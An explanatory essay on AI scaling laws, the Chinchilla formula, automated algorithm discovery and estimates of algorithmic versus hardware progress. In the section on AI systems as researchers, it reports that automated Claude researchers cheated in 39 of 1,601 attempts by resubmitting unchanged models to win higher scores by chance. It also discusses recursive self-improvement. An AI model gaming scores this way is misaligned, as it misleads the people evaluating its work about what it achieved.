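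*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists GPT-3's scores for comparison with later systems. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions answered from memory, GPT-3 got 14.6% right without examples and 29.9% with 64 examples. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it got 64.3% without examples and 71.2% with 64. On MMLU, a set of exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it got 43.9% with five examples. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, the average human rater got 34.5%, and experts get about 90%.

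Systems trained specifically for a task still scored well above GPT-3. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-3 scored 60.5% without examples, not far above chance, while the best specialised system scored 91.4%. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the scores were 78.9% and 93.9%.

GPT-3 is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the "build it" objection. It kept GPT-2's learning algorithm and nearly all of its design, so most of the improvement must have come from scale. By learning to predict text, it also learned to do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams, which earlier researchers would have treated as separate problems. But the scaling law predicted only the loss, not how low it had to be for the network to translate or learn from examples, and the forecasts of human-level AI were about abilities of that kind.

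### The Chinchilla formula

After GPT-3, laboratories followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues on how to spend compute. For ten times as much compute, that advice was to make the network about 5.5 times as large and to use 1.8 times as much data. Networks grew to 530 billion parameters while their training data mostly stayed near 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, checked the advice by training more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

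L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will say next. The second term is the added loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the added loss from the limited amount of training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For example, DeepMind's earlier network Gopher had 280 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D). N^0.34 is about 7,800, so the size penalty is 406.4/7,800 = 0.052. D^0.28 is about 1,635, so the data penalty is 410.7/1,635 = 0.251. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the avoidable loss comes from too little data, and a larger network cannot remove that part.

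| Network | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Gopher, 10 times larger | 2.8 trillion | 300 billion | 0.024 | 0.251 | 1.965 |
| Gopher, 100 times larger | 28 trillion | 300 billion | 0.011 | 0.251 | 1.952 |
| Infinitely large network | no limit | 300 billion | 0 | 0.251 | 1.941 |
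| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

The first tenfold enlargement reduces the loss by 0.028 and the second by only 0.013, although each multiplies the training compute by ten. Chinchilla, the network that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their formula, is a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, which counts two operations per parameter for each prediction and four for the backward pass. This gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, so the two networks used similar amounts of compute.

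Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and beat it in 51 of the 57 subjects. In a forecast by 73 people, the best system was expected to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. By the formula, Chinchilla gave the right token a typical probability of 14.4%, compared with 13.6% for Gopher. The loss alone is a poor guide to what a system can do, because this small improvement in prediction came with a gain of nearly eight points on exam questions.

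The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better version of the procedure that adjusts the connection strengths, and DeepMind had only these two large runs to compare. Still, most of the change was in how DeepMind divided the compute between network size and training data. Neither the learning algorithm nor the Transformer was new. Laboratories had spent large budgets on networks that were too big for their data, so having a working algorithm and more compute did not ensure that they used the compute where it helped most.

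Kaplan and colleagues got the division wrong partly because of how they trained their networks. The training program makes large adjustments early and smaller ones towards the end, on a schedule set in advance, and they used the same schedule for every network. A network judged halfway through the schedule looks worse than it would have if the schedule had ended there, so their method underrated short training runs. Many of their networks were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

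### What later refits changed

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best division of compute in three ways, and the formula's results differed somewhat from those of the other two. For Gopher's budget, the formula gave 40 billion parameters, while their first method gave 67 billion. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to another collection of text, assuming that α and β are equal, and got about 0.353 for both. With those values, the best network for Gopher's budget has about 70 billion parameters, the same size as Chinchilla.

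The refit also weakens one result in the table, because an infinitely large network trained on 300 billion tokens would now do slightly better than Chinchilla. But the gains from enlarging the network without adding data still level off. A Gopher ten times larger would only match Chinchilla, using nearly nine times Chinchilla's compute.

The exponents matter because of how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives it from the formula:

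D/N is proportional to C^((α − β)/(α + β)).

With the original exponents, ten times as much compute raises the ratio of training tokens to parameters by about 25%. With equal exponents the ratio stays constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter in the 2023 refit. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the network afterwards, so a company with many users has reason to train a smaller network for longer than the rule specifies.

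The formula's constants differ between methods. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage step by step instead of writing it token by token. The exponents were similar, but the best use of a given amount of compute required 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as for ordinary models, and a correspondingly smaller network. Hestness and colleagues had likewise found that changing the method moves the curve more than it changes its slope.

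Extrapolating the formula to much larger networks, as forecasters must, is less reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the original fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) then used the original series of networks to test the formula's forecasts. The formula describes the networks well when it is fitted to all of them, but when it is fitted only to the smaller ones and used to predict the larger, the errors grow as the gap in compute widens.

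OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, remained confident in the laws. He wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that one could spend "arbitrary amounts of money" for predictable gains. MacKenzie points out that a logarithm means diminishing returns. He also cites a finding by the institute Epoch AI that the training compute of leading models had grown at least fourfold every year since the early 2010s. By Kaplan's law, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise puts the benefit of doubling either model size or data at a few percent. These laws apply to learning to predict text and do not cover the newer practice of using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

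By the mid-2020s the supply of text had also become a limit. Sutskever, who had since left OpenAI, argued that compute was still growing but data were not, because "we have but one internet". The quality of the text also matters. Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher who works on Maltese, told MacKenzie that much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation. A model trained on all of it performs much worse than one trained on a smaller, carefully chosen part. The Chinchilla formula would predict the opposite, because it gives every token equal weight.

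## How computing power is used to find better algorithms

Backpropagation already existed, so its success at large scale only partly answers the sceptics. The brain-scale forecasts also depended on powerful computers helping researchers find an algorithm they did not yet have. Faster computers would help if researchers find algorithms mainly by testing candidates, because they could then test more of them.

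### Trial and error by researchers

Branwen now believes that research on neural networks largely consists of trying versions of a method until one works, then finding out why it works and simplifying it. A method often depends on hyperparameters, settings such as the number of layers or the size of each training step that researchers choose before training begins. Branwen told Patel that a small change in these settings can make a huge difference to the results. Researchers who have enough compute for only a few runs usually see the method fail and move on, but more compute lets them keep trying.

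Suppose a method works with one in fifty of the settings that seem reasonable. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98^k, which is about 10% for five tries and 98% for 200. A laboratory with 40 times as much compute could make 200 tries instead of five, and would almost certainly find a method that the smaller laboratory would probably dismiss. But if only one setting in a million works, 200 tries have a 0.02% chance of success, and researchers need a theory to narrow the search. McCarthy in effect thought general intelligence was a problem of this kind.

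Branwen says people underrate trial and error because research papers present discoveries as the product of insight, however they were made. Researchers know how much luck went into their own work, he says, but assume that other laboratories get their results by thinking. One of his examples is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. By his account, DeepMind trained many versions with different settings and noticed that the models got better as it reduced the program's search through future moves. His general claim is hard to check because the obvious evidence is the published papers, which he distrusts.

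### The residual networks of 1988

Branwen also says that residual networks were published in 1988 and worked, but that people forgot them because computers could run them only at a uselessly small scale. By his account, they did not revolutionize deep learning until 2015.

The later paper starts from a puzzle. By 2015 better starting strengths, and a way of rescaling the signals between layers, had largely solved the vanishing gradient problem. Yet He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that adding layers to an already deep network made it worse, even on the pictures it had trained on. This should not happen. A 34-layer network can match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and letting the other 16 pass their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution. So the researchers made passing the input along the default:

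y = F(x) + x.

Here x is the input to a small group of layers, F(x) is what those layers compute from it, and y is the output. If the layers compute nothing useful, training only has to push F(x) towards zero. Adding x to F(x) needs no extra connection strengths and almost no extra calculation.

| Layers | Error without shortcuts | Error with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

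The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures for which the network's first guess was wrong. The shortcuts made almost no difference with 18 layers, but with 34 they lowered the error by 3.5 percentage points. Researchers who could train only the smaller network would have had little reason to keep the shortcuts. Kaiming He and his colleagues went on to train a network with 152 layers, and a combination of several networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses missed the correct category for 3.57% of the pictures, compared with 16.4% for AlexNet three years before.

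The 1988 paper Branwen means is evidently *Learning to Tell Two Spirals Apart* by Lang and Witbrock, since his site hosts a copy. Their network received the position of a point and had to decide which of two intertwined spirals it lay on. The error signal weakens at every layer as it travels back through a network, so they added shortcut connections. According to *Two Spirals*, a record of results on this problem kept by Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon, the network had three layers of five units between the inputs and the output, and every unit received signals from all the earlier layers. It had 138 adjustable numbers and needed about 20,000 passes through 194 training points.

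The 1988 network is closely related to a residual network, since both let signals skip layers. But each shortcut in the 1988 network was an ordinary connection with its own learned strength, so nothing passed through unchanged by default, as it does in a residual network. Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced residual networks, acknowledge a long history of shortcut connections and claim only their particular version as new. Branwen's statement would be accurate if he had said "shortcut connections" instead of "ResNets".

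Neural network training has grown greatly in scale since the late 1980s. Fahlman's record measures computation by how often a program multiplies a value or an error by a connection strength. By that measure, the whole 1988 training run took about a billion multiplications, while the 34-layer residual network uses 3.6 billion to process a single picture. Its training ran for up to 600,000 steps of 256 pictures each, or roughly 1.7 × 10^18 multiplications if the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. A 10-MIPS machine of the late 1980s would have needed more than 5,000 years to do this, even at one multiplication per instruction.

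The small test was also a poor guide to which ideas to pursue. An ordinary network without shortcuts, but with twice as many adjustable numbers, learned the spirals in 13,900 passes. That was fewer than Lang and Witbrock needed with the same basic algorithm, although the settings were different. A smaller network without shortcuts needed 300,000 passes. The fastest recorded method, Cascade-Correlation, adds units to the network while it learns and took 1,700 passes. A researcher choosing a direction from these results would have picked Cascade-Correlation, but OpenAI did not use it to build GPT-3.

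The example supports Branwen's view that a correct idea can look unimportant until computers are fast enough. It is weaker evidence that trial and error produced the idea, because both papers give a reason for their shortcuts. The researchers might have made up those reasons afterwards, as Branwen would suspect, and the papers don't show whether they did. However the idea arose, compute also helped by revealing the problem that He and colleagues solved, since nobody could notice that a network with 34 layers did worse than one with 18 until computers could train both.

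### Automated search

A program can also generate the candidates itself, as Moravec hoped when he imagined evolving the algorithms. Some of the clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives rewards and changes itself so as to receive more. Its update rule determines how each experience alters the network's connection strengths. Researchers developed such rules by hand over many years, and a central idea in them is the value function, which estimates the total future reward from a situation s:

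V(s) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

The r's are the rewards at successive steps. The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much.

*Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists earlier attempts to automate parts of this work, including a 2018 system that learned its own measure of error. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for an entire update rule, including what the system should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The search produced an alternative to the value function. It used only toy problems, but the resulting rule also worked on Atari video games, at a level that Oh and colleagues call "non-trivial".

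In 2025 Oh and others followed this with DiscoRL. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), its rule can match or beat rules designed by people on Atari and two other sets of games. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, shows how the search works:

1. Thirty-two agents, each controlled by a neural network, play games. The current update rule, which is also a neural network, decides how the agents learn from them.
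2. The program calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' learning. This is a gradient, as in backpropagation, but for the rule instead of the player.
3. The program combines the results from all the agents and adjusts the rule.
4. Each agent has a limited lifetime, after which a new one takes its place, so the rule has to keep working for beginners.

The search takes a lot of experience. According to *GREMLIN*, finding DiscoRL's best rule from 57 Atari games took about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. A person making ten moves a second without a break would need 108 years to play that much. The smaller project used 224.8 million steps, less than a hundredth as many, and its agents received short lists of numbers instead of images.

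These results suggest that people can obtain a learning algorithm without first understanding it. Nobody derived DiscoRL's rule from theory. But its designers chose the games, the form of the rule and the measure of success, and they searched for the rule with an older, gradient-based learning algorithm that people had devised.

In other searches, people decide even more in advance. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) looked for new rules only within mirror learning, an existing theoretical framework developed by people. This restriction makes success more likely but rules out any discovery outside the framework. The result of even a broad search depends on the settings in which it is run. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* points out that DiscoRL found its rule with agents playing alone, which leaves open how well the rule works alongside a teammate that is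 also learning.

More recent systems search through computer programs. In AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and evolutionary selection keeps the better versions. This search is less blind than the one Kurzweil expected to get stuck, because a language model trained on a great deal of code can propose larger and more sensible changes than random mutation can. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve among several such projects and notes its reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets programming agents rewrite their own code and keeps a branching archive of versions according to their test scores, although parts of the search procedure stay fixed.

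All of these systems need an automatic test that uses little enough computing power to run many times. For general intelligence this is a serious obstacle, because the search can only be as good as the test.

### Learning procedures inside trained networks

DiscoRL's learning rule is a trained network that trains other networks, so researchers can deliberately produce a learning algorithm by training. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from its prompt may have come about in the same way, without anyone intending it. If GPT-3 really learns from the examples in the prompt, backpropagation must have stored the procedure it uses in its connection strengths. That would partly answer sceptics who asked where new learning algorithms would come from.

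However, the examples in a prompt may only show GPT-3 which of its existing abilities to use. On the factual test Natural Questions, 64 examples doubled its score. These were other questions with their answers, so they could hardly have taught it the facts it needed. More likely, they showed what kind of answer was expected. A made-up code would be a better test of learning, because the network could learn the key only from the examples.

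It is easier to check for a real learning procedure in DiscoRL and similar systems than in GPT-3, where any such procedure is mixed up with everything the network has memorised. *GREMLIN* froze each finished rule and used it to train new agents from scratch for 4 million steps. These agents know nothing at the start, so any improvement comes from learning under the rule.

Branwen thinks there is no master algorithm and that a large network is a huge collection of small programs, each of which solves a narrow problem. This theory of intelligence suggests that the search for a special algorithm was a mistake. On this theory, training searches for the small programs, and more compute lets it search through more and longer ones. He argues that one can always extract a small network that does a particular task as well as the large one. That shows that the solution to a single task can be small,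 but not that the large network contains nothing more general, such as a way of combining solutions for a new task. He also inferred the theory from the success of scaling, so it is not separate evidence that scaling will continue to work.

### AI systems as researchers

By 2026, AI systems could read research papers, propose methods, write code and run experiments. A company with more computers could therefore run more AI researchers, which brought the view that computing power will produce the algorithms closer to being literally true than it had ever been.

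*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to search for training methods that reduce misbehaviour in small language models. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes. Five copies of Claude worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round a copy proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and posted the score for the others to see. The leading method reduced the misbehaviour in all ten cases, even on a test that the copies had never seen.

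The team also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of the problems. On the seven problems they chose, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is not quite fair, since the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But a copy of Claude cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. At those rates, five copies working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding training runs, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

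The automated researchers mostly applied methods that people had already published. In 98% of their attempts to stop models agreeing with mistakes, they trained the model on better answers that it had generated itself, which builds on earlier work. When the team removed the survey of past research that the automated researchers read at the start, their best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement, although each version was run only once. Starting them from a human idea made no difference. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Two of the three authors worked at Anthropic, so these results come partly from the company whose product they concern.

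Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents a harder kind of problem, with no automatic score to improve. An Opus 4.8 agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each of two research questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

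The agents completed all the engineering without help, but they lacked judgement about which experiments would answer the question. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Neither agent spent even half of its model budget, and more compute would have been of little use without better judgement about how to use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems when it was given one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, but Kirgis and colleagues released the material for others to judge.

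AI companies report much greater progress inside their own laboratories. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models carry out. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured.

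These are Anthropic's own figures. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, reports that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that letting AI assess work done by AI is risky and that there is no standard method.

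Even accurate ratings would not show how much faster research goes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how the company ran into Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. Claude wrote code so quickly that human review of the code became the bottleneck. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

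1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose the index measures shares of working time. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the overall speed, the 90% of work on which AI at least collaborates would have to be done about 2.25 times as fast. The larger gain could therefore come from work that people still direct.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent months investigating this with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its main result, reported in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This estimate is better evidence than the company's index because outsiders made it. However, METR's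 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Research that is twice as fast does not necessarily keep accelerating. The "RSI" in the blog post's title stands for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn. If one improvement makes research 10% faster, and this leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5%, and so on, research ends up about 21% faster. If each gain is instead at least as large as the one before, the acceleration continues until something else runs short, such as chips or people to check the results. The blog post says that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic had removed the analysis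 of bottlenecks from the public version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders have little evidence to judge this by. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that public evidence on the subject comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

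## How much of the progress is due to hardware and how much to algorithms

A forecast of AI based on the price of computers is reliable if faster machines account for nearly all the progress, but unreliable if better methods do. Several groups have tried to measure the two contributions. Their estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from less than 2 times to 60 times, and some of the researchers now doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two.

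### Holding performance fixed

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. To track it, researchers choose a level that some older system reached and look for the smallest amount of training compute with which newer methods get there. If the requirement falls from 100 units to 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute combines this with the growth in the machines:

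effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

A laboratory with ten times the physical compute of the base year and methods four times as efficient has 40 times the effective compute. This means that with the old methods, it would need 40 times the base year's physical compute to get the same results.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured algorithmic progress in image recognition. They trained later networks until each one matched their own copy of AlexNet, which had the correct label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training pictures. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, took about four, with half as much calculation per pass, and so needed 44 times less compute. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. Over the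 seven years between the two designs, Moore's Law would have made the training 11 times cheaper.

The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its makers had stopped training there, the gain would have been 30. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early designs can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress, because early designs might never reach it.

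The method also measures progress only after someone has first reached the target. Hernandez and Brown thought the gains before that point could be far larger. They guessed that DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well. The "build it" objection is about finding a method that works at all, so this is a serious omission for anyone who uses the figures against it. The 44-fold reduction in compute after AlexNet is little guide to how hard it was to develop AlexNet.

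### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain for text prediction without retraining old systems. They collected published results for 231 models and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more as time passes:

effective parameters = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

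effective data = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

N and D are the actual numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the year a model came out, and Y₀ is the base year. The fitted values of a and b give the speed of algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two later figures, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year based on falling prices.

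From 2014 to 2023, a gain of this size each year adds up to a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew 22 billion times. Since the two factors multiply, a fair way to divide the credit is on a log scale, where multiplication becomes addition:

algorithms' share = log(algorithmic gain) / (log(algorithmic gain) + log(growth in physical compute)).

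With base-10 logarithms this is 4.3/(4.3 + 6), or 42%, which leaves 58% for physical compute. Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in prediction itself, by averaging what each factor adds over the different orders in which the factors could be introduced. By that measure, compute accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5 to 40%.

They were cautious about the factor of 22,000. They did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, because nobody had trained the early designs with enough compute to make the comparison.

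Parker Whitfill later also objected that the formula assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Those with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the two advantages are hard to separate in the fit. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, concedes that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

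### Newer estimates

Measures of text prediction are less useful for recent models, which companies train to answer questions and solve problems. Benchmarks test these abilities directly, but each one covers only a narrow range of difficulty before models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

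score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − d))),

where m is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that did.

They used this scale to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given ability was falling. According to Epoch AI, their main approach gave a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. Two other analyses of the data gave 10 and 20.

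In the post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a higher estimate, a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. He drew a line through the models that had reached a given ability with the least training compute. "Catch-up" means that another model had usually reached that ability before.

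Trend lines for algorithmic progress are often fitted to only a few models, which can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

Catching up may also be easier than leading. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and used 3% of the compute. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, even though the larger model had to be trained first. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the MIRI post thought the post's rate of progress was too high, partly because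 developers were more likely to have tuned the later models to the benchmarks.

The table applies the log-scale formula to these estimates, assuming that physical compute grows fivefold a year, close to the rate Epoch AI found for leading models.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Algorithms' share | Physical compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 41% | 59% |
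| Ho and colleagues (2025), low end | 2 times | 30% | 70% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main figure | 6 times | 53% | 47% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), high end | 50 times | 71% | 29% |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 63% | 37% |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 72% | 28% |

The 2024 estimate implies that compute mattered more, while the MIRI post implies the opposite. Anson Ho's own guess in 2026 was a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, a range that would be hard to use as evidence for either side.

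Physical compute can grow through higher spending and running more chips at once, as well as through better hardware. Hernandez and Brown reported that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's Law, at a doubling every two years, accounts for a factor of 8. The remaining factor of 37,500 came from spending more money and running more chips at once. With the 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that they measured up to 2018, effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. On a log scale, better chips contributed about 13% of that growth, algorithms 20%, and spending and running more chips at once 67%. The brain-scale forecasts extrapolated how much compute a fixed sum would buy, so they covered only the contribution from better chips, which was the smallest of the three in those years.

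### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these divisions assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). To find out which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain, they took a small modern Transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, including changes to the function that determines each unit's output, how the network tracks word order, and how it adjusts connection strengths.

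Most of the improvements increased efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the complete modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design, because the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues then allowed for advances they had not tested, such as better training data and networks that use only some of their connections for each token. The total was still less than 100, which left a factor of about 290 still to be explained.

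The explanation they propose is that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes and fitted a curve to each:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

L is the loss, C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no network can remove. At equal loss, the two equations imply that the LSTM needs more compute than the Transformer by a factor that grows roughly as C^0.39, where C is now the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in that compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one.

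Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable 2023 model. At that scale, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with Transformers that divide compute as Kaplan and colleagues advised gives a gain of 352 times. Switching to the Chinchilla division multiplies the gain by 3.7, and this effect also grows with scale. All the other improvements together multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a log scale. The 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger.

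Most of the smaller changes lowered the error without making the curve steeper, as the Baidu experiments of 2017 would suggest. A Transformer with several later improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. The move from LSTMs to Transformers, however, changed the slope.

If this is right, efficiency can appear to improve every year without any new inventions. Suppose a laboratory adopts a modern Transformer and then only buys more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the gap between them widens as computing power increases. It would be equally correct to compare the same models with an ordinary Transformer of the same kind, which would show no algorithmic progress.

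When an algorithm's benefit depends on the amount of compute, the split between hardware and algorithms is doubtful even if one knows all the numbers. In an invented example, a new algorithm is worth a factor of 10 on a small computer and a factor of 100 on one that is 1,000 times as powerful. The new algorithm on the big computer then matches what the old one would do with 100,000 times the original compute. If the algorithm comes first and the big computer second, the algorithm contributes a factor of 10, or 20% of the progress on a log scale. In the opposite order it contributes a factor of 100, or 40%, because the extra factor of 10 requires both the new algorithm and the big computer.

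Economic models of AI usually multiply algorithmic quality by compute and treat any progress that compute does not explain as algorithmic. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), recent work shows "conclusively" that this approach is wrong. The paper considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, even a huge leap in algorithms would not improve AI until more chips were available.

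That is too strong for the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated over several powers of ten in compute. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way and kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also admit that better settings might have improved the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale. Even so, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every version of the calculation.

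Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling all progress that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic", since much of it may come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining each year's published training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

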